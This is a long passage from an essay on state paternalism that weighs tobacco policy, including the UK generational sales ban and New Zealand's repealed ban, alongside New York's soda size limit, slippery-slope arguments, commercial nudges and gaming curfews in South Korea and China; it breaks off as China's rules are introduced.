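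In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The heads of seven American tobacco companies still told Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction, and had lied about it for decades.

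People smoke for more than the nicotine. In a 2015 trial, Eric Donny and colleagues gave 840 smokers free cigarettes for six weeks, and most of the smokers did not know how much nicotine their cigarettes contained. By the end, the group with the least nicotine was smoking about 15 cigarettes a day, compared with 21 in the group with a normal dose. Removing nearly all the nicotine therefore cut smoking by less than a third, perhaps because a habit can continue after the reward that formed it is gone.

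### Warnings, taxes, advertising bans and plain packets

A printed warning is the mildest measure, because it gives people a reason not to smoke without restricting their choice. Even Mill accepted warnings. A tax interferes more, since it also raises the price for informed adults who enjoy smoking. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10 percent price rise reduces consumption by about 4 percent in rich countries. Mill objected to taxing alcohol just to deter drinkers, but he approved of taxing it heavily if the state needed the revenue. His distinction is hard to apply to tobacco taxes, which usually both deter smokers and raise revenue.

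An advertising ban restricts the company much more than the smoker, who can still buy the same cigarettes at the same price. Britain took cigarette advertisements off television in 1965 and banned most other tobacco advertising from 2003. By then the packet was the main advertisement left, and in December 2012 Australia required every brand to use the same drab brown packet, with the name in a standard typeface. At the same time, the pictures of diseases caused by smoking grew to cover 75 percent of the front.

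The economist Tasneem Chipty estimated the effect for the Australian government in 2016. She used a monthly survey that had interviewed about 700,000 people since 2001, and adjusted for tax rises and the existing decline in smoking. In the 34 months after the change, 17.2 percent of people aged 14 and over smoked, on average. Her model predicted that about 17.8 percent would have smoked if the packets had stayed the same. The difference of 0.55 percentage points is roughly 100,000 people. It is about a quarter of the total fall in smoking between the three years before the change and the 34 months after it.

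The estimate has weaknesses. Every Australian got the new packets at once, so there was no comparison group, and nobody can separate the effect of the plain design from that of the larger pictures. Ashok Kaul and Michael Wolf, whose research Philip Morris funded, found no effect on smokers aged 14 to 17 in data from the same survey. But each month's sample included only a few hundred teenagers, too few to reveal a small change. A 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, accepted a fall of about half a percentage point, but with low confidence. Plain packets probably reduced smoking a little without preventing anyone from buying cigarettes.

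### A ban by date of birth

The UK Parliament's *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 29 April, prevents people born after 2008 from buying cigarettes by making it an offence to sell them tobacco, rolling papers or herbal cigarettes. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day the oldest of them turn 18, so nobody loses an existing legal right to buy. Retailers no longer have to work out a customer's age. They need to check only whether the customer's date of birth falls before the cut-off, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) points out.

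In England and Wales, the law penalises sellers, who face a fine of up to £2,500, and any adult who buys cigarettes for someone the ban covers. In 2050, a woman of 41 could therefore be breaking the law by buying cigarettes for a husband a month younger. By contrast, the Maldives, which introduced a generational ban in November 2025, also forbids the people it covers to smoke.

Supporters expect large but slow benefits. *New year, new smokefree future*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2 percent in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050, and that the policy will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. No country has kept such a ban long enough to test these forecasts, which depend on how many young people will buy from smugglers or older friends. The longest experience is with a local ban in Brookline, Massachusetts. According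 to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, Brookline was the first town to adopt a generational ban, and tobacco companies failed to overturn it in court.

New Zealand legislated first, passing a law in December 2022 with the same cut-off date as Britain's, but the ban never took effect. The law would also have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from 6,000 to 600 and removed 95 percent of the nicotine from cigarettes, according to RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024). The three measures were due to take effect in 2024, 2025 and 2027. Modelling cited in *The Political Determinants of Oral Health Inequalities* suggested that together they would prevent more than 8,000 deaths over 20 years and narrow health inequalities affecting Māori.

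A new coalition government repealed all three measures in February 2024. According to PHCC, a New Zealand public health research centre, it used urgency, a procedure that skips committee hearings and public submissions. Casey Costello, the minister responsible, called the law an untested regime focused on prohibition and said that vaping was already helping people quit. Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, said the repeal would kill people and increase smoking. The country's two largest tobacco companies had strongly opposed the original law. *Looking back and planning ahead* describes the "Save our Stores" campaign as an industry front that appeared to come from shopkeepers.

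Smoking has not increased since. The share of adults who smoke daily fell from 6.7 percent to 5.9 percent in the year to 2025/26, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand daily smoking rate falls below 6 pct for 1st time* (2026). Among Māori it was 13.9 percent. Daily vaping stood at 11.2 percent among all adults and about 25 percent among those aged 18 to 24. These figures support Costello's claim that smoking could fall without a ban. They do not show how much further it would have fallen with one, particularly among Māori. The generational ban would not have started until 2027.

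The issue is still unsettled in New Zealand. Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Labour promised in August 2026 to restore the policy. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the final count left the governing coalition without a majority and dependent on a small centrist party to stay in power. Even a ban meant to be lifelong may be repealed when the government changes.

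### Goodin and Conly on the smoker's choice

If adults freely accept the risks of smoking, a ban overrides their consent. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *No Smoking* (1989) that this consent is much weaker than it looks. Most smokers start before they are old enough to make binding decisions about their lives. By the time they are old enough, they are addicted, so continuing to smoke doesn't show that they have reconsidered the risk and accepted it.

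Goodin takes the argument further by comparing addiction with slavery. Mill held that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. Goodin thinks the same applies to a well-informed adult who chooses to become addicted. If he is right, even someone who starts at 30 after reading all the medical evidence would have no right to smoke.

In a 1991 essay, *Permissible Paternalism*, Goodin discusses Rose Cipollone, an American who started smoking at 16 because it seemed glamorous and died of lung cancer at 58. Her preference for cigarettes did badly on all four of his tests, which ask whether a preference serves what the person cares about (she cared about her health and smoked brands whose advertisements reassured her about it), whether it is settled (she began as a teenager), whether she would choose to have it (she tried to quit), and whether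 it is really her own (advertising had helped to form it). Goodin concludes that overriding such a preference can respect the person who has it.

The survey evidence fits much of this account. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American adult smokers in 2022 wanted to quit. Just over half had tried in the past year, but fewer than one in ten had succeeded. When Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 smokers in four rich countries in 2002, about 90 percent said they would not have started smoking if they had their lives over.

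The comparison with slavery is less convincing, because slaves could not choose to leave slavery, whereas many smokers quit. The United States now has more former smokers than current ones, and many of those who quit did so without treatment. Goodin needs only the weaker claim that quitting is so hard that continuing to smoke is poor evidence of consent. But the strength of that argument varies from one smoker to another, while a ban on sales applies to all of them.

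In *Against Autonomy* (2012), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues for banning cigarettes outright, and her argument does not depend on addiction. She holds that people are generally bad at choosing the means to their own goals. Even when they have the facts, they discount the future, trust their luck and give in to habit. Most people want a long and healthy life, but lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average. Conly therefore compares a ban to helping someone with a task they have already taken on.

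Conly accepts such a ban only if it serves the person's own long-term ends, it works, its benefits outweigh its burdens, and no less burdensome measure would work as well. She rejects laws meant to give people better values. She also prefers open coercion to many nudges and, as Sunstein notes, is wary of manipulation because it is in tension with autonomy. On this view, openly forbidding a sale may be more honest than arranging a display to influence people without their noticing.

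Conly's argument depends on knowing people's ends and how much each matters to them. A smoker may want to live to 90 and also want a cigarette with friends after dinner. If he gives up some years for that pleasure, he might have misjudged the means, or he might value the years less than Conly expects. Mill thought that officials would often get such cases wrong because they work from "general presumptions" about people they have never met. Cigarettes are a relatively easy case for Conly because so many smokers say they regret starting. The presumption that people are mistaken about the means to their ends would be much weaker for mountaineering, which is also dangerous but which few climbers regret taking up.

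### The Millian reply

Critics in Mill's tradition say that many adults know the risks well. The economist Kip Viscusi, in *Smoking* (1992), analysed a survey of more than 3,000 Americans and found that smokers put a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer at about 37 percent, when the true figure was nearer 10 percent. Lawyers for the tobacco industry had commissioned the survey, but later studies also found that people overestimate this particular risk.

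The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that people can know the statistics and still misjudge their own risk. Young smokers tend to see little danger in the next cigarette and expect to stop before the danger adds up. In American research on high school students who smoked daily, only 5 percent thought they would definitely be smoking five years later, but about three-quarters were still smoking seven to nine years later. They had been right about the risk of cancer but had underestimated addiction, which gives a soft paternalist grounds for interfering, at least with the young.

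Addiction that begins in youth does not obviously justify a lifelong ban. The US Surgeon General reported in 2012 that 88 percent of adults who had ever smoked daily first tried a cigarette by 18, and 99 percent by 26. A minimum age of 26 would therefore cover the ages at which nearly all daily smokers first try cigarettes, and leave older adults free to buy them. Supporters of the generational ban answer that 26-year-olds would buy for their younger friends, and that a fixed age implies smoking becomes safe at that point. These are reasonable points about keeping cigarettes from the young, but they do not show that a 40-year-old's choice to smoke would be uninformed or involuntary.

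Kemi Badenoch, then a Conservative minister, objected in 2024 that people born a day apart would permanently have different rights. A ban that applied to every adult would avoid this inequality, but would leave several million addicted smokers with no legal supply. Setting the ban by birth date lets them keep buying cigarettes, but it treats one group of adults as Mill said his society treated its labouring classes. No one in that group was old enough to vote in the 2024 general election, which chose the House of Commons that passed the law; the oldest were 15. They will be able to vote for its repeal, but for decades most voters will be people the ban does not affect.

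Smokers' wish to quit helps show where soft paternalism ends. A smoker who keeps failing to quit has a goal of her own that her habit defeats. Free treatment clearly respects that goal, and so might a limit she sets for herself. In 2012 Simon Chapman, an Australian public health researcher, proposed requiring smokers to hold a licence with a daily maximum they chose themselves. Anyone who gave up the licence for good would get their fees back. The scheme would still burden smokers who were content, and it would require a record of every purchase, but it would let people decide how much help they wanted.

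About a third of American smokers do not say they want to quit. A ban on sales to all adults would override their choice in order to help the other two-thirds, which would be hard paternalism toward that third. We also can't assume that everyone who says they want to quit would consent to a ban, because people can want to reach a goal without wanting the government to take away the alternative.

The British ban is harder to classify because most of the people it applies to have not started smoking. A 17-year-old who has never smoked cannot want to quit. Regret among older smokers is good evidence of how she would later feel if she started, but it only predicts a wish she does not yet have. While she is young and likely to underestimate addiction, the ban can count as soft paternalism. If she still cannot buy a cigar at 45, when she is fully informed about tobacco, the same law has become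 hard paternalism. The ban also covers pipe tobacco and snuff, but the evidence about teenage addiction and regret comes mostly from cigarettes.

Removing the nicotine, as New Zealand planned to do, would interfere differently. People of any age could still smoke, but the product would no longer make it hard for them to stop. This responds to Goodin's concern about consent. If few people wanted such cigarettes for long, a critic might call the policy prohibition in effect, but their loss of interest would also suggest that the nicotine, more than the taste or the ritual, had kept them buying.

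### Frightening pictures as manipulation by the state

Around the end of 2000, Canada became the first country to require photographs of diseased mouths and lungs on cigarette packets, and more than a hundred others have followed. If alluring pictures of smokers are manipulative, frightening pictures of patients might be too. Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. He observes that the pictures are designed to create a visceral response, and that they do create one. He thinks whether they are manipulative depends partly on what people understand after seeing them. If the pictures improve understanding, there is a good argument that they are not manipulative.

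Noel Brewer and colleagues tested such pictures on 2,149 American smokers in a trial published in 2016. For four weeks, they put either a picture warning or a text warning on each participant's packets. Forty percent of those with picture warnings tried to quit, compared with 34 percent of those with text warnings. The pictures made people feel worse, but also made them think more about the harms of smoking and talk more about quitting. This suggests the fear prompted some reflection rather than simply replacing it.

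Sunstein sees two possible justifications for the pictures even if they do not improve understanding. They may save many lives that plain facts would not, or they may correct a bias, because smokers who can recite the statistics do not fully appreciate the risk. He adds that tobacco advertising had already worked on people's emotions, so the government might be entitled to "meet fire with fire". He also gives the reply that two wrongs do not make a right and that a government should treat smokers as adults.

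The argument from fire is weaker in countries that have banned tobacco advertising and branded packets, because only the state still puts emotive pictures on packets there. Older smokers may have started because of past advertising, but a 20-year-old in Australia has hardly seen any.

A more common defence is that the state acts openly. Officials publish the rules, usually invite comments beforehand, and print the warning in plain view. Sunstein regards openness as necessary but not sufficient. A cinema that announced it was showing subliminal advertisements would still wrong its audience. A vote in parliament would not remove the objection either, because the objection belongs to the individuals who do not want to be manipulated.

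But people can examine a photograph, unlike an announced subliminal flash. A smoker can ask whether cigarettes cause the disease in the picture, and how often. If they rarely do, the picture misleads, however openly the government displays it. American courts have also considered whether picture warnings are factual. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down a set of them, after the trial judge found that they aimed to provoke an emotional response and went beyond purely factual information. In 2024 another appeals court accepted a revised set as factual, though litigation over it continued.

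### The Nazi campaign against smoking

Critics of tobacco control sometimes say that Nazi Germany had it first. Proctor's *The Nazi War on Cancer* (1999) shows that this is largely true. In 1939 Franz Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men, and found that three of the patients and 14 of the healthy men were non-smokers. In 1943 researchers in Jena published a larger study that also linked smoking to lung cancer. The link became widely accepted only in the 1950s, through the work of British and American scientists.

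The Nazi regime banned smoking in many offices and hospitals, and the air force and the post office restricted it on their premises. A 1941 decree banned advertisements that presented smoking as harmless or manly. From July 1943, people under 18 could not smoke in public. Wartime rationing gave women fewer cigarettes than men and gave pregnant women none.

Much of this resembles later democratic policy, but the reasons were often different. Nazi health propagandists told people that their bodies belonged to the nation and that they had a duty to be healthy. Campaigners worried about damage to the race's "germ plasm" and associated tobacco with Jews and other supposedly degenerate groups. Hitler's chancellery paid for the institute in Jena that produced the 1943 study. Its director, Karl Astel, was an SS officer and a racial hygienist who took part in the programme to murder disabled people.

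The campaign was also half-hearted. Tobacco taxes supplied about a twelfth of the state's revenue, and the party's stormtroopers had earned money from their own brand of cigarettes. The government claimed authority over every part of life, but it could not, or did not really want to, stop people smoking. German consumption rose from 570 cigarettes per person in 1932 to 900 in 1939, while French consumption rose only from 570 to 630.

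The Nazi campaign against smoking does not make restricting tobacco totalitarian. Cigarettes cause cancer regardless of who discovers it, and a ban on smoking in hospitals protects patients under any government. Proctor himself rejects using this history to discredit tobacco control. Democracies based their tobacco policies mainly on later research rather than the Nazi example. Their parliaments could also reverse those policies, as New Zealand's has.

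The history undermines the idea that sound science and a real health benefit are enough to make a restriction benign, since Astel's institute had both. It is also a reason to look closely at the arguments democracies use. Goodin and Conly appeal to what smokers themselves want, or would want on reflection. Ministers often add that smokers cost the health service money and lose working days. This may be true, but an argument that adults must stay healthy because the economy needs their labour is closer to the Nazi "duty to be healthy" than to anything in Goodin or Conly.

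## New York's limit on soft drink sizes: the slippery slope argument

Tobacco policy moved from printed warnings to generational bans in about sixty years, and critics of paternalism have long expected food to follow. Their best-known example is New York City's limit on soft drink sizes. In September 2012 the city's Board of Health, at the urging of Mayor Michael Bloomberg, voted to stop restaurants, cinemas, stadiums and street carts from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 fluid ounces, a little under half a litre. A seller who broke the rule risked a $200 fine.

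The rule had many gaps. It left out diet drinks, alcohol, pure fruit juice and drinks that were more than half milk. Supermarkets and most convenience stores were exempt because the state, not the city, inspected them, so 7-Eleven could keep selling its Big Gulp. Customers could also buy two cups, or refill one. City officials reasoned that people tend to finish whatever is in front of them and that few would bother with a second cup. The rule was not strictly a nudge, because it forbade an option, but like many nudges it relied on habit. Leslie John and colleagues tested the officials' reasoning in experiments published in 2017. People bought less when the seller divided a large drink between two cups, but drank more when refills were free.

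The rule never took effect. A judge blocked it the day before it was due to start, and in June 2014 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against the city by four votes to two. The majority held that the Board of Health, whose members the mayor appoints, had exceeded its powers, because limiting portions involved "complex value judgments concerning personal autonomy and economics" that elected legislators should make. The court did not find that anyone had a right to a large drink, and the City Council could have passed the same limit. In 1987 the court had used similar reasoning to strike down a state health council's restrictions on smoking, and two years later the legislature passed its own. A limit on a regulator's authority may therefore only delay a policy, although the Council never revived the limit on drink sizes.

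### How mild rules might grow

Three years before the New York vote, the economists Rizzo and Whitman explained in *Little Brother Is Watching You* how mild paternalism could lead to harsher kinds. They were criticising the "new paternalism", which uses psychology to help people get what they themselves want, supposedly with little loss of freedom. They argue that accepting a mild measure makes a harsher one more likely, though not inevitable. People who accept a good measure now can't ensure that a bad one will be refused later, because different people may be in charge by then.

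The slippery slope begins with vague concepts such as "excessive impatience", a common justification for taxing unhealthy food. Suppose a woman values $100 in two years the same as $90 in one year, but values $100 in one year the same as only $80 now. Today she would choose $100 in two years over $85 in one, but when the year is up she takes the $85. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and new paternalists usually side with the patient plan. Rizzo and Whitman reply that the inconsistency doesn't show which preference is mistaken. The person at the counter may know better than the planner how good the drink will taste. Without an agreed standard of patience, nobody can say when a sugar tax is high enough.

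Vagueness makes small steps easier, and so does an existing policy. A city that already collects a tax of $1.00 can raise it to $1.25 at little extra administrative cost. Voters with no time to study a policy may reasonably take an existing law as a sign that similar laws are acceptable. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of smoking on American aircraft. Regulators separated smokers from other passengers in 1973, banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on all domestic flights in 1990, and extended the ban to international flights in 2000. The example supports the slippery slope argument less than it seems to, because cabin smoke reaches everyone and the evidence on second-hand smoke was also growing in those years.

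People tend to drop a theory's qualifications when they apply it. Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2003 that, leaving aside the cost of running it, a paternalist rule is justified if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than zero. Here *p* is the share of people who make mistakes, *B* is what each of them gains, and *C* is what the rule costs each of the others. Suppose 20 percent of customers would gain $10 each from a size limit and 80 percent would lose $3 each. Among a hundred customers, the gains total $200 and the losses $240, so the rule fails. Yet Camerer and colleagues also wrote, in a looser summary, that such policies are beneficial on balance as long as *p* is above zero. They clarified this in their next paragraph, but Rizzo and Whitman doubt that policymakers will be so careful.

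Interest groups then push for changes that suit them. Rizzo and Whitman suggest that milk producers could favour ever tighter limits on soft drinks. They also cite the political scientist J. Eric Oliver on the lowering of the official threshold for being overweight in the late 1990s. The change added almost 40 million Americans to the group classed as at risk, and the international report behind it came largely from a task force whose main funders made weight-loss drugs.

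Officials presumably have the same biases as everyone else. In one experiment, people split about evenly between a cheap camera and a medium-quality one, but leaned towards the medium one when an expensive model was added. A politician with this bias will like whichever policy falls between two others. Once a label is law, a tax looks like a compromise between the label and a ban. Once the tax is law, a size limit looks like a compromise between the tax and a ban. Rizzo and Whitman call this part of their argument the most tentative, since nobody had tested such biases in this setting.

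An experiment in *Protection from oneself*, by the economist Grossmann (2026), gives the slippery slope argument some support. Each participant in a large American sample set rules for another person, who could open boxes worth $20 each, one of which hid a bomb that wiped out all the winnings. The rule-setter could cap the number of boxes, impose a one-day wait, or do both. About 40 percent did both, and those who imposed a wait did not relax the cap. Soft measures do not seem to replace hard ones. But the experiment did not follow rule-setters over time, so it can't show that a soft rule leads to a hard one later.

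Richard Thaler, who developed the idea of nudging with Cass Sunstein, did not take the argument very seriously. In a 2010 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he diagnosed Whitman and Rizzo with "nudgephobia", a fear of being gently nudged down a slope while standing on a flat surface. Whitman replied in *My Fears Affirmed* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that Thaler kept returning to harmless private examples, such as the order of food in a cafeteria, and ignored the much wider set of policies that new paternalists had proposed. The complaint was fair, because Sunstein and Thaler themselves describe a continuum that runs from the cafeteria through compulsory cooling-off periods to motorcycle helmet laws.

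### Voters and shoppers

In *Paternalism and Psychology*, the economist Glaeser (2006) thinks voters have little reason to try to stop bad policies, even when these arrive in small moves. A shopper who is wrong about a product bears the cost and so has an incentive to find out the truth, while a voter who is wrong about a policy gains from learning the truth only if their vote decides the election. Even a voter who wildly overestimated that chance at 5 percent would have only one-twentieth of the shopper's incentive. At a more realistic one in a million, avoiding a $500 mistake is worth $500 to the shopper and a twentieth of a cent to the voter.

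Glaeser adds that companies can usually persuade a few officials more cheaply than millions of customers. He concludes that the flaws psychologists have found in human reasoning strengthen the case for limited government. David Friedman, in *Obesity, Wireheads, and the case for and Against Paternalism*, draws a similar conclusion from his own difficulty losing weight. He admits that he may misjudge his own welfare, even in predictable ways, but he can trust himself to care about it, whereas anyone who decides for him will probably serve their own interests.

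The argument works best for purchases that people can learn from. Someone who buys shoes that pinch will choose better next time, but someone who drinks a litre of cola a day may not learn of the harm until a doctor diagnoses diabetes twenty years later. Glaeser also concedes that a government can study a question once on behalf of everybody. Poorly informed voters may reject a good rule as easily as they accept a bad one. In a *New York Times* poll in August 2012, 60 percent of New Yorkers called the size limit a bad idea, but we can't tell from the theory whether they were right.

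Glaeser thinks soft paternalism prepares the way for hard paternalism by changing what people approve of. After the American government began warning about cigarettes in the 1960s, annual consumption fell from 2,768 cigarettes per person in 1963 to 1,320 in 2004, though he says it would be foolish to credit the warnings with the whole decline. With fewer smokers to object and more people who disliked smoking, taxes and restrictions became easier to pass.

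### From a label to a ban

The same series is easy to imagine for sugar. A label lists a drink's calories, a tax raises its price, a size limit removes the largest cup, and a ban removes the drink. Each measure's failure is an argument for the next. If people ignore the label, a tax may deter them. If they keep buying the drink despite the tax, a smaller cup may help them stop sooner, and if they then buy two cups, the only measure left is a ban.

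These measures do not become steadily harsher for everyone, though. A tax of one cent an ounce adds 32 cents to a 32-ounce drink. The New York limit would have made the same customer carry two cups and perhaps lose a bulk discount, so a thirsty person might have preferred it to the tax. A ban is different because it leaves no legal way to get the drink, so it seems natural for a legislature to stop short of one. But Sunstein and Thaler made even this distinction less clear by remarking that people who must wear helmets can choose to risk the penalty. Rizzo and Whitman reply that by this reasoning drug users are also free if they accept the risk of prison.

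New York moved along the series partly because earlier attempts had failed. Chain restaurants there began posting calories in 2008. The state's governor proposed a soft drink tax that year and again in 2010, but the legislature would not pass it. In 2011 federal officials refused to let the city stop people from buying soft drinks with food stamps. Bloomberg proposed the size limit in 2012. This fits one of Rizzo and Whitman's mechanisms, in which a government that has not reached a goal it committed to looks for a stronger measure.

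Later events give some support to both sides of the argument. More than 40 countries had taxed sugary drinks by 2020, according to the psychologist Hertwig (2023) in *The citizen choice architect in an ultra-processed world*. Mexico introduced a tax of one peso a litre in 2014, raised it to about three pesos in 2026, and added a lower tax on sugar-free drinks. Britain began taxing sugary soft drinks in 2018 and announced in 2025 that it would include sweetened milk drinks and lower the sugar threshold. France banned free refills in 2017 and England did so in 2025, whereas New York's limit would have allowed them. In 2025 US federal officials also began letting states exclude soft drinks from food stamps, a restriction that applies only to poor people.

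But Denmark abolished its soft drink tax in 2014, partly because Danes were shopping across the border in Germany. Norway ended its tax in 2021, and Israel repealed its tax after about a year. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, voted to repeal its tax ten weeks after it took effect in 2017. Mississippi forbade its towns to limit portion sizes, and California barred new local taxes on soft drinks until 2031. No other American city seems to have adopted New York's limit.

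Rizzo and Whitman predicted that "backward" slippage towards less regulation was unlikely, partly because they expected interest groups to push mostly for more. That prediction has not held up well. Soft drink companies have at least as much to gain from repeal as milk producers have from restrictions, and in Cook County the drinks industry and Bloomberg paid for rival campaigns.

Their more modest claim, that a first step makes the next more likely, is harder to judge. Mexico and Britain fit it, but worsening obesity and new research could explain both steps. A proper test would compare similar places that did and did not take the first step, to see which went further. Even that would miss some cases, because a persuasive warning may stop people from taking the first step and so prevent the later ones.

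Concern has also spread from soft drinks to ultra-processed food, industrial products made with ingredients that home cooks don't use, such as emulsifiers and artificial flavours. One study cited by Hertwig found that such food supplies almost 58 percent of the calories Americans eat. In December 2024 a young Pennsylvanian, Bryce Martinez, sued 11 companies, blaming their products for the diabetes and liver disease he developed by age 16. A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2025, mainly because he had not said which products caused his illness. In December 2025 San Francisco sued 10 companies under consumer protection and public nuisance laws, and likened their methods to those of the tobacco industry.

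The move from soft drinks to such a broad category is roughly what Rizzo and Whitman would expect. They observe that a butter knife resembles a steak knife, which resembles a dagger, which resembles a sword. Similarly, cola resembles sweetened yoghurt, which resembles much packaged bread. But courts can stop this progression by asking for proof about a particular product, as Martinez found.

### More regulation and totalitarian rule

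A country could come to regulate food heavily without moving towards totalitarian rule. To show that mild food rules lead to heavy regulation, a critic needs evidence that they make stricter rules more likely. A critic who claims that they lead to totalitarian rule needs evidence that they weaken courts, elections, the press or private associations, or that officials use the powers they gain against opponents.

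Rizzo and Whitman argue only for the first slope. Glaeser does say that paternalist arguments for serving the state had terrible results in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but he describes both as having fewer checks and balances. This suggests that the lack of checks was the main cause of the harm. The history of the Weimar law of 1926 also supports this, since the Nazis discarded its safeguards. Norway has had a state monopoly on selling wine and spirits since 1922, and it is one of the freest democracies in the world.

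American Prohibition is a more worrying case. The ban on alcohol lasted only from 1920 to 1933, but in 1928 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case against a Seattle bootlegger, that federal agents could tap telephones without a warrant. That ruling stood until 1967. The powers a government gains to enforce a paternalist rule can therefore outlast the rule by decades. New York's limit would have needed only the inspectors who already visited restaurants. A complete ban on soft drinks would probably lead to smuggling and then to demands for stronger policing, so the last step on the first slope would do the most to make the second slope plausible.

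### Commercial nudges and self-nudging

Ivanković and Engelen (2022), in *Market nudges and autonomy*, argue that commercial nudges threaten people's autonomy more than the government nudges that critics worry about. In a liberal democracy, a government nudge should be easy to resist, serve people's interests as they see them, and have a public justification. Elections, courts and newspapers put some pressure on officials to meet these conditions, while a company has a reason to meet them only when doing so is profitable.

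One example comes from the psychologist Dan Ariely. *The Economist* offered a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together also for $125. Of 100 students, 84 chose the combined offer. Hardly anyone wants the print-only option, but it makes the combined offer look like a bargain. When Ariely removed it, only 32 chose the combined offer.

One such trick may do little harm, but shoppers meet many in a day. Ivanković and Engelen call this nudge stacking, and suspect that it burdens poor people most, since money worries already take up much of their attention. They admit that nobody has yet measured the combined effect of stacked nudges. They advise governments not to respond with nudges of their own, which would add to the stack, and instead suggest measures such as removing advertisements from some public spaces.

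The philosopher Mark White takes the opposite view. He argues that companies openly pursue profit and customers know to be on their guard, whereas a government that nudges people presumes to know what is good for them. Ivanković and Engelen reply that a general suspicion of companies does not help people recognise a particular trick, and that indifference to a customer's interests is also disrespectful. They seem right that the public conditions are stricter on paper. But New York's limit had a public justification, and most residents still opposed it. A lawsuit by business groups, including the soft drink industry, stopped it.

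Ivanković and Engelen also report that Christopher McCrudden and Jeff King criticise how scholars describe the New York rule. Sunstein explained it as a way to correct customers' tendency to choose large cups, but it could equally well be a limit on harm by manufacturers. Hertwig goes further. He thinks Mill could not have imagined how deeply companies would reach into private life, with crisps designed for the perfect crunch and combinations of fat and refined carbohydrate that rarely occur in nature. If this engineering does serious harm, he argues, taxes and regulation are not simply paternalistic.

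Hertwig also wants people to learn to arrange their own surroundings, which he calls self-nudging. Someone who understands why defaults work can, for instance, set a reliable news site as their homepage, and can change it back at any time. Because people do this to themselves, nobody has to guess what they want. Rizzo and Whitman also favour such private self-control, such as putting the biscuits on a high shelf, and think policymakers should look for it before they consider paternalism. They fear that official control may displace it, and cite a study in which students whom the researchers paid to take an inconvenient test were less willing to set themselves a penalty for missing it. But Hertwig considers taxes and regulation necessary and wants self-nudging in addition to them, so they still disagree.

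Critics answer that none of this shows where regulation should end. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Hidden Premise* argues that proposals to regulate digital platforms lack a limiting principle, and the objection applies to food as well. If crisps can be taxed because they are engineered to be irresistible, it is hard to see why a skilled chef's pastries should not be taxed too. Ivanković and Engelen recommend concentrating on the practices that most threaten autonomy in decisions that matter, but "most" and "matter" are the kind of vague words that Rizzo and Whitman warn about.

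Rizzo and Whitman offer a sharper line, based on whether a policy infringes anyone's rights of person or property. This would separate a café owner who moves the cakes from a government that bans them. Taken strictly, it would also count against making restaurants print calories on their menus, even though this gives customers information and takes away none of their choices. Another option is an arbitrary line, which can last. Most countries have treated 18 as the start of adulthood for decades, though few people think anything special happens at that age. A sixteen-ounce limit would also have been arbitrary, and the city would have had to keep explaining why it should not be twelve.

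## Gaming curfews in South Korea and China: one rule under two governments

A gaming curfew needs a cut-off time, and any choice is as arbitrary as New York's sixteen-ounce limit on sodas. South Korea chose midnight for children's online games in 2011, and China chose 10 p.m. in 2019. Both rules applied to game companies and did not punish children, and officials in both countries said that children lack self-control. South Korea is a democracy and China is a one-party state, so comparing their curfews helps test whether the line between protection and control depends on the rule itself or on the government imposing it.

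### South Korea's midnight shutdown

South Korean civic groups began asking for a curfew in 2004 because they thought teenagers were losing sleep. Several bills failed before the National Assembly passed one in April 2011. From 20 November, companies could not offer online games, other than mobile games, to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Offenders risked a fine of up to 10 million won ($8,560) or up to two years in prison, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korea plans to abolish gaming curfew*.

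Before South Korea's curfew took effect, a cultural organisation appealed to the Constitutional Court on behalf of students and their parents (Caoili, 2011). Game companies also sued. In *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2015) list the rights at stake as teenagers' freedom to play, parents' right to bring up their children, and companies' freedom to do business.

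In April 2014 the court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It agreed that young people have a right to play games, but thought online games were popular and addictive enough to justify a limit for under-16s. It treated online games as a special case because playing with other people keeps children at the screen for longer. It also said that parents' rights are not absolute.

Global Voices' *South Korea's late night gaming ban for kids ruled constitutional* (2014) collected some public reactions to the ruling. One person asked whether chicken should have a curfew too, if being addictive was enough to justify one. Others asked why cram schools could keep children up late, but Seoul already made them close at 10 p.m., a rule the court had upheld in 2009. The legal scholar Hwang (2014), in *Youth Protection and Limit of State Paternalism*, made the more serious criticism that the judges saw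 young people only as objects of protection and did not understand the importance of family autonomy. A mother who was happy for her son to play until one on a Saturday night had no say under the curfew.

In the summer of 2021, Microsoft complied with the curfew in a way that left the building game *Minecraft* open only to adults in South Korea, and players petitioned the government. According to the Korea Economic Institute, public debate had by then turned towards teenagers' self-determination and parents' right to set their own rules, and two ministries turned against the curfew. The Assembly repealed the law on 11 November. One of the government's reasons was that children now also spent their nights on mobile games, videos, web comics and social media, according to The Korea Times (2021). An older voluntary scheme remained, which lets families ask a company to block a particular game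 at hours they choose.

### China's three hours a week

China first tried to change the games. A system introduced in 2007 required games to halve a child's rewards after three hours of play and stop them after five. The system did not work well. In November 2019 the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses games, limited under-18s to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

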